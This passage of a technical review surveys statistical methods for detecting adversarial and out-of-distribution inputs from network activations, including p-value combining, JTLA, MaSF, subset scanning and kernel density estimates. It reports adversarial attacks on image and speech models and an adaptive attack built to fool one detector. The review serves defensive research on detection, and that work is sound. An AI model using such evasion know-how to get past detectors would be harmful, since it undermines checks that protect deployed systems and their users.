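Fisher's method almost misses the single extreme unit, because random variation in the other 99 masks it. But it easily detects the small shift across all the units, which Bonferroni, Simes and the harmonic mean miss at the 5% level. These three formulas depend mostly on the smallest p-values, so they suit anomalies that strongly affect a few units.

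The Simes value is never larger than the Bonferroni value, because it is the minimum of a set of numbers that includes the Bonferroni value. The difference matters most when the reference set is small. With 499 reference inputs, no p-value can be below 0.002, so in a layer of 1,000 units the Bonferroni value is always 1. But if 100 of the units have p-values of 0.002, the Simes value is 1,000 × 0.002 / 100 = 0.02. Haroush and colleagues chose Simes over Bonferroni for this reason. They also rejected using the smallest p-value without a correction, since in a large layer some unit will nearly always have the lowest possible p-value.

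All four formulas lose sensitivity when a detector adds units that the anomaly doesn't affect. A larger m raises the Bonferroni and Simes values, and in Fisher's method each extra unit adds noise.

No formula is best for every anomaly. Magesh and colleagues show this with two independent scores that each follow a standard normal distribution on ordinary inputs. If an anomaly raises one score by 1 and lowers the other by 1, their sum does not change, so a detector that adds them catches only 5% of these anomalies at a 5% false alarm rate. Applying Simes to the two upper-tail p-values catches about 17%. If the anomaly raises both scores by 1, the sum catches about 41% and Simes about 32%. Magesh and colleagues prefer Simes because an operator rarely knows which pattern to expect.

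### When units move together

The last column of the table shows how dependence affects Fisher's method. If 100 units are perfectly correlated, so that they always have the same p-value, 99 of them add no information. An input with p = 0.3 is unremarkable, but its Fisher statistic is −2 × 100 × ln 0.3 = 240.8, which on 200 degrees of freedom gives a combined p-value of about 0.026. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, the detector would flag every input with p below 0.31, and so 31% of ordinary inputs.

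Units in real networks depend on one another, though not as perfect copies, because they all respond to the same input and each layer is computed from earlier ones. Haroush and colleagues found strong correlations between the p-values of neighbouring layers, especially near the end of the network. In a DenseNet, an image classifier in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones, even distant layers were correlated.

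Bonferroni is valid under any dependence, but it is needlessly conservative when units are correlated. Simes is valid for independent p-values and for many kinds of positive dependence, but not in general. Bates and colleagues proved that the closely related Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid with a shared calibration set. Their proof covers p-values from different inputs, so it does not show that Simes is valid here, where all the p-values come from one input. Magesh and colleagues therefore use stricter thresholds, which limit the false alarm rate under any dependence between the scores and for the particular calibration set in use.

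A more general remedy is to treat the combined value as an anomaly score and rank it against the combined values of a calibration set. In the example of 100 copies, the calibration inputs have inflated Fisher statistics too. If an input has p = 0.3 in every unit, about 30% of the calibration inputs have a Fisher statistic at least as large, so its final p-value is about 0.3. This method doesn't require the chi-squared distribution or a model of how the units depend on one another.

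Ranking restores the false alarm rate but not the lost sensitivity. On ordinary inputs, Fisher's statistic has a standard deviation of 20 with 100 independent units and 200 with 100 copies of one unit, so an anomaly has to shift the statistic much further to stand out when the units are copies. Haroush and colleagues suspect that this hurt their detector on the DenseNet. They tried sorting the layers into groups with low correlation, then applying Fisher's method within each group and Simes' method across groups, but the improvement was marginal.

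### JTLA: the classes of an input's neighbours

Raghuram and colleagues based their detector, JTLA (Joint statistical Testing across DNN Layers for Anomalies), on the general algorithm described earlier. It produces one number per layer instead of one per unit, in the following steps.

1. JTLA records the input's activation vector at each chosen layer and shortens it with a projection that tries to keep neighbouring points together. In one layer of the CIFAR-10 network, this reduces 65,536 numbers to 580.
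2. At each layer, it finds the input's k nearest neighbours in the reference set and counts how many belong to each class. The rule for k is the number of reference inputs to the power 0.4, rounded up, so 8,000 inputs give k = 37.
3. It measures how far these counts are from the usual ones for the predicted class. The statistic is Σ kᵢ ln(kᵢ / kπᵢ), where kᵢ is the number of neighbours in class i and πᵢ is that class's usual share.
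4. It converts each layer's statistic to a p-value by ranking it among reference inputs with the same predicted class. It also computes a p-value for every pair of layers, which is the share of those inputs whose statistics are at least as large in both layers.
5. It combines the p-values with Fisher's formula or the harmonic mean.
6. It turns the result into an anomaly score and compares this with a threshold set on ordinary inputs.

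As an example of the third step, suppose that the network classifies an image as a dog, that k is 10, and that the neighbours of such images are usually 90% dogs, 5% cats and 5% other animals. The statistic is about 0.7 if this image's neighbours are nine dogs and one cat, and about 15 if they are three dogs and seven cats. An adversarial image that started as a cat could well produce the second pattern in the earlier layers, before the network arrives at "dog".

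The statistic uses the neighbours' classes but ignores their distance, so an input far from all the reference data can look ordinary if its nearest neighbours are mostly dogs.

For the CIFAR-10 network, JTLA combines 36 p-values, one for each of the eight recorded layers (including the input) and one for each of the 28 pairs of layers. To detect adversarial examples, it repeats the calculation for each of the ten possible true classes, because its score compares the predicted class with the most plausible alternative. To detect out-of-distribution inputs, it uses the negative logarithm of the combined value for the predicted class as the score.

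Raghuram and colleagues also tested a version without a combining formula. It treats the statistics from all layers as one vector, measures the average distance from that vector to its neighbours among the reference vectors, and ranks this distance. This accounts for dependence between layers but needs more data.

#### Tests and results

The experiments used three collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. The adversarial examples came from FGSM, Carlini–Wagner and projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters an image in many small steps. JTLA had five competitors:

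- **Deep Mahalanobis** measures the distance to the centre of each class, adjusted for the spread of the activations.
- **Local Intrinsic Dimensionality (LID)** estimates how many dimensions the data fill around an input.
- **Odds** adds noise to the input and observes how the logits change.
- **Deep kNN** counts neighbours from other classes.
- **Trust Score** compares the distances to the predicted class and to the nearest other class.

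The first two learn from examples of anomalies, while JTLA and the other three use only ordinary inputs.

JTLA did better than all five in most of the adversarial tests on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On MNIST, Odds and Trust Score sometimes matched or beat it. On out-of-distribution images, it beat Deep kNN and Trust Score but not Deep Mahalanobis, which had been trained on other out-of-distribution images. One round of the CIFAR-10 experiments took about 3 minutes with JTLA, 15 with Deep Mahalanobis, 143 with Odds and half a minute with Trust Score.

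The next table compares versions of JTLA by average precision, which is the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial, averaged over thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1. The PGD attack changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, and a change this small is hard to detect.

| Version | SVHN, PGD | SVHN, C&W | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher, layers and pairs | 0.738 | 0.963 | 0.771 | 0.966 |
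| Fisher, layers only | 0.739 | 0.963 | 0.773 | 0.967 |
| Harmonic mean, layers and pairs | 0.730 | 0.961 | 0.761 | 0.965 |
| One vector, no formula | 0.716 | 0.956 | 0.744 | 0.965 |
| Fisher, final layer only | 0.635 | 0.914 | 0.740 | 0.966 |

Using several layers helped a great deal on SVHN but made no difference against the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, and the layer pairs added nothing. Carlini–Wagner works directly on the logits, so the final layer may already contain most of the evidence.

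Fisher's method did slightly better than the harmonic mean, which surprised Raghuram and colleagues because the method assumes independent p-values and theirs were clearly dependent. But Fisher's method needs independence only for its sum to follow the chi-squared distribution, which JTLA does not use. Average precision depends on how a detector ranks inputs, and Fisher's sum can rank them well even when the p-values are dependent. Haroush and colleagues correctly point out that JTLA's combined value is not a valid p-value, but the false alarm rate does not depend on its validity because JTLA sets its threshold from the scores of ordinary inputs.

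Raghuram and colleagues also designed an attack against JTLA. The attacker knows the network and alters an image so that its neighbours in every layer come from the wrong class. On MNIST, the Fisher version's performance got much worse as the alterations grew, while the performance of the version without a formula declined less. The attack was designed to fool the Fisher version, so the other version may still be vulnerable to an attack that targets it.

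### Simes over channels, Fisher over layers

Haroush and colleagues' detector, MaSF (Max-Simes-Fisher), combines p-values from individual channels in stages. It reduces each channel to its highest value anywhere in the image and converts that value to a two-sided p-value for the predicted class. It then combines the p-values within each layer using Simes' formula, combines the results from all the layers using Fisher's formula, and ranks the Fisher statistic against its values on held-out images. Combining channels within each layer before combining layers prevents a layer with many channels from dominating the result.

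They chose this design by testing eight combinations on 18 pairings of a network and a source of out-of-distribution images. The networks were a DenseNet and a ResNet-34, each trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN. The out-of-distribution images came from the other datasets or from two sets of larger photographs reduced in size. The figures below give the average share of out-of-distribution images each design caught while flagging 5% of ordinary images.

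| Channels | Layers | Highest value in each channel | Average value in each channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simes | Fisher | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Fisher | Fisher | 95.3% | 89.8% |
| Simes | Simes | 95.3% | 87.9% |
| Fisher | Simes | 90.1% | 80.1% |

Fisher's formula worked better across layers, which suggests that an anomaly affects many of them. Using many layers mattered far more than the choice of formula, since the best detector that used a single layer near the output caught only 64.7%.

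Haroush and colleagues suggest that Simes worked better across channels either because only a few channels react to an anomaly or because the channels are too strongly correlated for Fisher's method. Another of their experiments favours the second explanation. When they kept a random 10% of the channels in each layer, the average fell only from 96.4% to 95.2%, and with 5% it was still 94.5%. If only a few channels reacted to an anomaly, such small random samples would usually have missed them.

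The next table compares MaSF with other detectors on the same 18 pairings. The Gram-matrix method measures how far products of pairs of channels fall outside the range seen in training. Residual flow extends Deep Mahalanobis with a learned density model.

| Detector | Average caught | Worst pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Network confidence | 46.8% | 15.0% |
| Deep Mahalanobis | 86.2% | 41.9% |
| Residual flow | 89.6% | 48.9% |
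| Gram matrices | 94.9% | 80.4% |
| MaSF | 96.4% | 83.7% |

In this comparison, MaSF took all its rankings from training images to match the other methods, so these results have no guaranteed false alarm rate.

Most of these pairings are fairly easy, because the unfamiliar images look quite different from the training data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are much more alike, and MaSF did worse at telling them apart than the network's own confidence, which detected only 27.6% of the unfamiliar images on average. When Haroush and colleagues raised the final layer's share of the weight in Fisher's sum to a quarter, MaSF's average was 23.2% on these harder pairings and 94.2% on the original 18.

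With half the weight on the final layer, the ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 detected no out-of-distribution images at the 5% threshold. The final layer had 100 units, but each class had only 500 reference images. The layer's p-values were so coarse that in-distribution and out-of-distribution images often tied at the lowest possible value, and no threshold could separate them.

MaSF needs little computation. Haroush and colleagues timed it on MobileNet-V2, a small image network for phones and similar devices, using a graphics processor. The network took 12.4 milliseconds per image and MaSF's calculations took another 11.6, compared with 28.7 for Mahalanobis distances and 394 for Gram matrices. The MaSF figure excludes the time to look up p-values, so the total time is somewhat higher. Keeping only 10% of the channels should cut the calculations about tenfold.

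### Newer detectors

Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) applied layer-wise p-values to language models in *Polysemantic Dropout*. They tested two models specialised in medicine, EYE-LLaMA for eye diseases and MentaLLaMA for mental health. They switch off a layer's most active neurons, five at a time and up to about 30, until another language model judges that the answer has changed. They hypothesise that answers to familiar questions stay the same with more neurons switched off. They rank the resulting score, rather than the activations, on a calibration set, repeat this for layers 7, 15 and 22, and merge the three p-values.

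They merge the p-values by averaging them and multiplying the result by a constant meant to keep it valid under any dependence. The arithmetic mean needs a multiplier of 2. For the harmonic mean they use ln 3, or about 1.1, but using the logarithm of the number of p-values is accurate only when that number is very large. With three p-values, the safe multiplier is about 2.7. The choice of multiplier doesn't affect the AUROC, because multiplying every score by the same constant leaves their order unchanged. The table gives the AUROC for two sets of unfamiliar questions, one about COVID-19 and one from medical entrance exams.

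| Model and questions | Layer 7 alone | Bonferroni | Harmonic mean | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EYE-LLaMA, COVID-19 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| EYE-LLaMA, exams | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| MentaLLaMA, COVID-19 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| MentaLLaMA, exams | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The geometric mean ranks inputs in the same order as Fisher's formula because both depend only on the sum of the logarithms of the p-values. As with MaSF, averaging evidence across layers worked better than relying on the most extreme layer. For EYE-LLaMA, Bonferroni did worse than layer 7 alone.

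Part of the gain from merging may come from breaking ties. Each layer's score can take only about six values, so many inputs tie on one layer but not on all three. For EYE-LLaMA on the COVID-19 questions, the layer 7 score had an AUROC of 0.53 before conversion to a p-value and 0.77 after. This difference is harder to explain, because the conversion does not reverse the order of any two inputs and so should hardly change the AUROC. The two versions may have differed in how they treated questions whose answer never changed.

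The measured false alarm rate stayed within the chosen limit for EYE-LLaMA but exceeded it for MentaLLaMA at some of the higher limits. Gupta and colleagues attribute the excess to calibration data that did not represent the training data well enough. The method is also slow because each layer can require several new answers to the same question.

Other recent detectors combine different quantities. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* trains a network for detection and tests several of its scores together, because an ordinary classifier may discard information that would reveal an anomaly. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) merges up to five layers of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, without using p-values. It converts each layer's output into class probabilities, which already share a scale. The merging adds little memory use or running time.

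## Searching for the most anomalous group of units

All four fixed formulas lose sensitivity when the anomaly does not affect many units. Subset scanning instead searches for the group of units whose p-values are jointly most surprising and uses that group's score as the anomaly score.

### Scoring a group

Most scans of network activations use the Berk–Jones score. For a group of k units, of which N_α have p-values at or below α, the score is

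k × KL(N_α / k, α), where KL(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the observed share of small p-values, x, lies from the expected share, y. The score is zero when the two shares are equal, and it grows with the excess of small p-values and with the size of the group. The search ignores groups with fewer small p-values than expected.

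Suppose a layer has 100 units and 15 of them have p-values at or below 0.05, when we would expect about 5. The whole layer scores 100 × KL(0.15, 0.05) = 7.0, while those 15 units alone score 15 × KL(1, 0.05) = 44.9.

No other group scores higher at this α. Leaving out one of the 15 units lowers the score by ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0. Adding a unit with p > α lowers the score to 41.2, because a smaller share of the group then has p ≤ α. For one input and a fixed α, the best group is therefore the set of all units with p ≤ α, and its score simplifies to N_α ln(1/α).

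Nobody knows the best α in advance, so the detector tries many and keeps the highest score. It only needs to try values of α equal to the p-values, because as α rises from one p-value to the next, N_α stays the same while ln(1/α) falls. The detector therefore sorts the p-values, multiplies ln(1/p) for the k-th smallest by k, for each k, and takes the largest result.

The main alternative is Higher Criticism, which measures the excess of small p-values in standard deviations:

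(N_α − kα) / √(kα(1 − α)).

Higher Criticism favours a few very extreme units. It gives the group of 15 a score of 16.9, but a single unit with p = 0.001 scores 31.6. Berk–Jones ranks the group higher, at 44.9 against 6.9 for the single unit. The two scores belong to one family. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), which scans text for hidden statistical marks, uses a "power-divergence" score with an adjustable parameter s. Setting s to 1 gives Berk–Jones, and 2 gives half the square of a standardised count like Higher Criticism.

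### Ordinary inputs have a best group too

If an ordinary input has exactly 5 of its 100 p-values at or below 0.05, the layer as a whole scores zero, but those five units alone score 5 × ln 20 = 15.0. The search always finds some group that looks unusual, so an operator has to rank the input's highest score among the highest scores of the inputs in a calibration set. McFowland and colleagues make the equivalent comparison using artificial data sets that contain no anomalies.

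Shuffling the p-values among the units would not work as a substitute, because when any set of units can form a group, every shuffled version has the same best score as the original. *Distribution-Free Detection of Structured Anomalies* (2015) points out that calibration by shuffling makes sense only if the permitted groups have structure, such as intervals in a sequence.

In the simplest case, with one input and a fixed α, the search ranks inputs exactly as a count of small p-values would, because its score, N_α ln(1/α), is that count times a constant. In the example, the anomalous input's score rises from 7.0 to 44.9, but this doesn't make the anomaly easier to detect because the ordinary input's score also rises, from 0 to 15.0. RangeAD, which counts the units outside a stored range, is in effect a scan with a fixed α.

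For a single input, the search adds the choice of α, which has a drawback. The table continues the example, with the anomalous input's other 85 p-values spread evenly between 0.05 and 1.

| α | Anomalous input: units at or below α | Score | Ordinary input: units at or below α | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15 | 44.9 | 5 | 15.0 |
| 0.20 | 28 | 45.1 | 20 | 32.2 |
| 0.37 | 44 | 43.7 | 37 | 36.8 |
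| 0.50 | 55 | 38.1 | 50 | 34.7 |

If the search can use any α up to 0.5, the ordinary input scores 36.8 and the anomalous one 45.1. If the units are independent, the ordinary score at α = 0.37 has a standard deviation of about 4.8, so the gap of 8.3 is less than two standard deviations. If the operator caps α at 0.05, the gap grows to 29.9 and the standard deviation to about 6.5, which makes the same anomaly easy to detect.

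A low cap, by contrast, can miss a small shift across many p-values. If an anomaly makes all 100 p-values a quarter smaller, the score at α = 0.05 rises only from 15 to about 20, which is well within normal variation. At α = 0.37 it rises from about 37 to 49, an increase of two and a half standard deviations. McFowland and colleagues therefore advise a lower cap when the operator expects obvious anomalies.

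### Scanning inputs and units together

The search works better when several anomalous inputs arrive together. McFowland and colleagues give the example of smugglers who hide drugs in hollowed-out pineapples. Each shipment may be only slightly heavier than normal, but a group of slightly heavy shipments from one country is suspicious.

The same can happen with activations. Suppose an attack affects 10 units in a layer of 1,000, and each affected unit has a p-value below 0.05 on half of the attacked images. A single attacked image then has about 54 or 55 small p-values instead of 50, which is well within normal variation. But over 20 attacked images, each affected unit has about ten small p-values, while an unaffected unit has one on average. The chance of an unaffected unit having exactly ten is about one in a hundred million.

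To find such a pattern, the detector has to choose both the inputs and the units. A layer of 100 units alone has 2¹⁰⁰ possible groups, or about 10³⁰. The linear-time subset scanning property, which Daniel Neill published in 2012, lets the detector skip most of the possible choices.

Take 20 fixed inputs and three units, A, B and C, which have 10, 6 and 1 p-values at or below 0.05. Any pair of units contributes 40 p-values in total, so the best pair must be the one with the most small p-values, which is A and B. The same argument holds for every group size. Only three groups can therefore be the best one:

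| Group | Small p-values | Berk–Jones score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 20 | 16.6 |
| A and B | 16 of 40 | 22.2 |
| A, B and C | 17 of 60 | 17.4 |

The detector sorts the units by their number of small p-values, then scores the top one, the top two, and so on. For J units, this takes J scores instead of 2ᴶ, and it always finds the highest-scoring group for the given α and inputs. The method works for any score, including Higher Criticism, that depends only on the group's size and its number of small p-values and that rises with that number.

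Sorting can also find the best inputs for a fixed group of units. When both are unknown, McFowland and colleagues start from a random set of columns (here, units), find the best inputs for it, then the best units for those inputs, and repeat until the score stops rising. In their experiments, this took fewer than three rounds on average. The result may be only a local maximum, where changing just the units or just the inputs would not raise the score, but changing both might. So they restart the search from other random sets, and report that 50 restarts usually come close to the true maximum.

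In *Deep Mining*, Speakman and colleagues applied the joint search to a 20-layer ResNet and CIFAR-10 images, some of which were altered with the Basic Iterative Method (BIM) to push each one toward a chosen wrong class. Detection improved as the share of altered images in the test set rose, as expected from the pineapple argument. An operator who must judge each input as it arrives cannot use this advantage, because there is no group of inputs to search. Later work uses the same procedure to find other kinds of groups. *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* (2021) looks for sets of computer-generated images, and *Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-based Subset Scanning* (2022) looks for unusual outputs of a generative model.

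### Altered images in an autoencoder

The most detailed image experiments scan one image at a time. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks via Subset Scanning of Autoencoder Activations and Reconstruction Error* (2020), Cintas, Speakman and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and then reconstruct it. They treated every position in every channel as a separate unit, so a layer with 16 filters on a 32 × 32 image has 16,384 units.

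The reference set held 7,000 ordinary images. The test set had 1,500 ordinary images and 1,500 adversarial ones that had all fooled a separate classifier. The table gives the AUROC for two of the four attacks, BIM and HopSkipJump. BIM was allowed to change each pixel by at most 1% of its range. HopSkipJump needs only the classifier's outputs. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

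| Layer scanned | Fashion-MNIST, BIM | Fashion-MNIST, HopSkipJump | MNIST, BIM | MNIST, HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.964 | 0.859 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Second | 0.519 | 0.515 | 0.975 | 0.998 |
| Third | 0.500 | 0.478 | 0.382 | 0.617 |
| Sixth | 0.342 | 0.331 | 0.259 | 0.255 |
| Seventh (last) | 0.594 | 0.691 | 0.693 | 0.882 |

The perfect scores on MNIST may be largely due to its blank backgrounds. A unit whose input is only background has the same activation on nearly every reference image, so even a tiny increase puts it above all 7,000 reference values and gives it the lowest possible p-value. When Cintas and colleagues mapped the anomalous pixels in the rebuilt images, they noticed that the pixels outside the object's outline distinguished altered images. The photographs in CIFAR-10 lack this advantage. The AUROC there was only 0.755 for an FGSM attack that could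 change each pixel by 10% of its range (about 25 of 255 brightness levels), compared with 0.997 for one that could change it by 30%.

Deeper in the network, the scan did worse than guessing. Cintas and colleagues explain that the autoencoder's middle layers make an altered image more like the familiar ones. That would account for an AUROC near 0.5, but 0.26 means altered images systematically had fewer high activations than ordinary ones. In a 2018 study using CIFAR-10 and a simple convolutional network, Speakman, Sridharan and colleagues noticed a similar effect, which they called "interference", where anomalous activations in the early layers suppressed the image's usual activations in later ones. An upper-tail p-value cannot detect a drop in activation, so a two-sided one might have worked better in these layers.

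Another experiment comes closer to testing whether scanning beats averaging. Cintas and colleagues scanned the autoencoder's error at each pixel and compared this with the average error over the image. On MNIST, scanning gave AUROCs of 0.98 to 1.00 over the four attacks, and the average gave 0.57 to 0.75. The gains were much smaller on Fashion-MNIST, where the AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.70 for BIM and from 0.94 to 0.96 for HopSkipJump. Even the large gains are not purely due to the search, because scanning also replaces each pixel's raw error with a p-value, which corrects for some pixels always being harder to reconstruct than others. A fairer comparison would have applied a fixed formula, such as Fisher's, to the same p-values.

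Contaminating the autoencoders' training set with BIM images lowered the first layer's AUROC on Fashion-MNIST from 0.964 to 0.909 at 1% contamination and to 0.823 at 9%.

### Altered speech

*Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* applies the same single-input scan to speech recognition. The attacks change a recording slightly so that the system transcribes it as a sentence the attacker chose. The experiments used the DeepSpeech and Lingvo recognition systems and recordings from Common Voice and LibriSpeech. Each test had 300 or 800 reference recordings, 100 or 200 other ordinary ones, and 90 or 100 adversarial ones. The search could use any α up to 0.5.

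| Layer scanned | DeepSpeech, Common Voice | DeepSpeech, LibriSpeech | Lingvo, LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.283 | 0.568 | 0.755 |
| Second | 0.158 | 0.038 | 0.491 |
| Third | 0.973 | 0.982 | 0.571 |
| Fourth | 0.903 | 0.527 | 0.479 |

The best AUROC, 0.982, beats the 0.930 of an earlier detector that checks whether parts of a recording are transcribed consistently. But it comes from the best of four layers, which was picked using the adversarial examples. An operator without such examples would not know to choose the third layer, and on Lingvo that layer is barely better than guessing. The second layer's AUROC is 0.038. Reversing its score would give 0.962, so the attack clearly affects the second layer, but in the opposite direction to the one the scan is designed to detect.

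The Common Voice result of 0.973 may also partly reflect a difference between the collection's training and test portions, because the reference and ordinary recordings came from the training portion and the adversarial ones from the test portion. All the LibriSpeech recordings came from the same portion, so such a difference cannot explain the 0.982.

An attacker who knows about the scan could try to keep the p-values evenly spread while altering the recording. Akinwande and colleagues argue that this would be too slow, because the existing attack on Lingvo already takes about ten hours per recording and the attacker would also have to fool the scan at every layer and for every group size. They also suggest picking the cap on α at random. But they did not run such an attack, and a long running time alone is a weak defence against someone who needs only one recording to work.

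### False statements in language models

Rateike and colleagues used the joint search to find false statements among true ones. The statements had the form "Surrey is a city in Kenya". The reference set held 1,500 true statements, and each test set held 800, of which 10% were false. They used Higher Criticism as the score and scanned BERT, an older model with 768 units per layer, and OPT, which has 6.7 billion parameters and 4,096 units per layer.

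False statements raised some activations and lowered others, so two methods were tested for covering both tails. One scans the upper and lower tails separately and flags every sentence that either scan returns. The other uses two-sided p-values and scans three times, removing the sentences it finds before each new scan. For comparison, a classifier was trained on 1,739 false statements and about as many true ones on other topics, such as animals and inventions.

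In the table, precision is the share of flagged sentences that were false, and recall is the share of false sentences that were flagged. Flagging at random would give a precision of about 0.10.

| Model and layer | Method | Precision | Recall | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 10 | Separate tails | 0.09 | 0.61 | 69% |
| BERT, layer 10 | Three two-sided scans | 0.11 | 0.63 | 56% |
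| BERT, layer 10 | Classifier | 0.10 | 0.73 | 74% |
| OPT, layer 20 | Separate tails | 0.45 | 0.61 | 13% |
| OPT, layer 20 | Three two-sided scans | 0.16 | 0.73 | 48% |
| OPT, layer 20 | Classifier | 0.33 | 0.74 | 23% |
| OPT, layer 24 | Separate tails | 0.69 | 0.42 | 8% |
| OPT, layer 24 | Three two-sided scans | 0.15 | 0.69 | 47% |
| OPT, layer 24 | Classifier | 0.27 | 0.75 | 28% |

On BERT, none of the methods beat random flagging. On OPT, scanning the tails separately had higher precision than the classifier but lower recall. This is a good result for a method that used no false statements as reference data, though the comparison slightly favours the scan because its reference set covered the test topic, while the classifier was trained on other topics. The 0.69 also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.27 over ten random test sets.

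A single two-sided scan of OPT's layer 24 had a precision of 0.81 when 10% of the sentences were false and 1.0 when 20% or 50% were. Its recall was about a quarter in all three cases. At 50%, a second scan raised recall to 0.51 and kept precision at 1.0, while a third raised recall to 0.75 but lowered precision to 0.78. Each scan therefore seems to find one cluster of similar sentences and miss the rest.

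The effect was even larger on a collection of stereotypes. Scanning OPT's layer 24 by separate tails was no better than random when 10% of the sentences were stereotypes, but at 50% it found 93% of them with a precision of 0.88. But the "normal" sentences in this test were unrelated to their context, so the scan may have separated sensible text from nonsense instead of detecting stereotypes. Replacing Higher Criticism with Berk–Jones changed most of these results only slightly.

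In the most recent of these studies, *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) used the scan to locate a pattern already known to be present. They gave language models statements that match or don't match 14 personas, such as a political conservative or a utilitarian, with at least 300 statements of each kind per persona. They then scanned the 4,096 units in the last layer of Llama 3 for those that respond to each persona. The ethical personas shared up to 17.6% of the units. The political ones overlapped less, and between 2.1% and 5.5% of the units were unique to each. A classifier that used only the selected units did as well as one that used all 4,096.

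### What the list of units explains

Unlike a fixed formula, the scan returns both a score and the group that produced it. An operator can use the group to see where in the network the evidence came from. When the scanned values are pixel errors, the operator can draw the group as a map on the image.

Some units are on the list by chance, not because the anomaly affected them. In the example with 100 units, 4 or 5 of the 15 units with p-values at or below 0.05 would be expected by chance. At α = 0.20, which gives a slightly higher score, the list grows to 28 units, and about 18 of them are there by chance. An ordinary input also produces a list, and all the units on it are there by chance.

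Lists can also be too long to be very useful. In the first two-sided scan of OPT's layer 24, the list for false statements contained 7% to 15% of the units, depending on the share of false sentences. The list for stereotypes contained about 40%, and the list for toxic text about 65%. Rateike and colleagues found that when most of the test sentences were false, a unit tended to appear in nearly all of the ten lists or in none. That is encouraging, but the ten test sets drew on the same pool of sentences and the same reference set, so the lists would have been fairly similar anyway.

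A unit's place on the list also doesn't show that it causes anything, since its activation may simply follow that of another unit that does. Rateike and colleagues suggest retraining only the listed units to reduce a model's biases, but only as a hypothesis, and the persona study did not alter any activations either. A proper test would change the listed units, change an equal number of randomly chosen ones, and compare the effects on the output. Similarly, the persona classifier needs to be compared with one that uses an equal number of randomly chosen units. In the image experiments of Haroush and colleagues, a random tenth of the channels detected anomalies almost as well as all of them, so a small set of units can work well without being specially selected.

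The list also does not show what the anomaly is. "Surrey is a city in Kenya" is false, but it also pairs two names that rarely occur together, and the p-values do not show whether the units responded to the falsehood or to the rare pairing. Single units may even be the wrong place to look. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the concepts a network uses need not line up with individual neurons. They found that the neurons inside a language model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one word position at a time, describe its computations about as compactly as features learned specially for that purpose. The scans of OPT and Llama 3 instead ranked the entries of the vector that each layer passes on to the next, where a concept may well be spread over many entries.

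## Kernel density estimates over a whole layer

Ranking units one at a time can miss an input whose activations are individually ordinary but unusual in combination. Suppose two units always have nearly equal activations, anywhere from 0 to 10. An input with activations of 8 and 2 breaks this pattern, but neither p-value is small because both values are well inside the normal range. A density estimate over the whole layer can detect this input because it uses the distances between complete activation vectors, and the point (8, 2) is far from the diagonal line along which the reference activations lie.

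### The formula

Most later work builds on the version of Feinman and colleagues, which has four steps.

1. Run the training images through the network and record each one's activation vector in the last hidden layer.
2. For a new input with activation vector z, look up the class that the network predicts and keep only the n reference vectors of that class, z₁ to zₙ.
3. Compute K(z) = (1/n) Σ exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖² / σ²), where ‖z − zᵢ‖ is the straight-line distance between the two vectors and σ is the bandwidth.
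4. Flag the input if K(z) is low. The usual anomaly score is −ln K(z).

A reference vector identical to the new one contributes 1 to the sum, one at distance σ contributes 0.37, and one at distance 3σ contributes 0.0001.

When Feinman and colleagues apply the formula to a hidden layer, they sum the contributions without dividing by n. This doesn't change how inputs rank within a class. But if one class has ten times as many reference vectors as another, its sums will be about ten times as large, and a shared threshold will flag too many inputs from the smaller class.

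Carnegie Mellon University's *Density Estimation*, a set of course notes, gives the general form:

p(z) = (1/n) Σ |H|^(−1/2) k(H^(−1/2)(z − zᵢ))

Here k is the shape of the bump, usually a bell curve, and H is a matrix that sets the bump's width in every direction. The factor |H|^(−1/2), where |H| is the determinant of H, keeps the total volume under each bump at 1. Feinman and colleagues use the same width σ in all directions and omit the constant factor, which doesn't change the ranking when σ is fixed. The course notes advise rescaling the data so that every coordinate has the same variance. Otherwise, the units that vary most dominate the distance.

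### Anomalies that land near the wrong class

The method assumes that an anomaly's activation vector lies away from those of its predicted class. An adversarial example's predicted class is wrong, and Feinman and colleagues consider three places where the altered image might end up. If it has crossed the class boundary but is still far from the wrong class's usual region, its density is low and detection is easy. If it is in a pocket of that region, or in a narrow gap where the two classes' regions almost meet, its density may be as high as an ordinary image's. Their second measure, the variation in the network's output, should help in the gap because the class boundary is close, but it may not help in a pocket far from the boundary.

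In a test on a few handwritten digits, the density for the original class fell and the density for the wrong class rose as the BIM attack altered each image step by step. The two densities usually crossed at about the step where the network's predicted class changed.

Density also doesn't measure how a point's neighbours are arranged. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, give an example in which an ordinary and an adversarial point both have a kernel density of 0.92 and 50 neighbours within the same distance. But their estimated local dimensions, based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance, are 1.5 for the ordinary point and 4.4 for the adversarial one.

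A kernel density estimate can't distinguish an anomalous input from a normal one at any bandwidth if both produce the same activations. For example, if a photograph of an unfamiliar animal produces the same last-layer activations as a photograph of a dog, both get the same density estimate.

### Choosing the bandwidth

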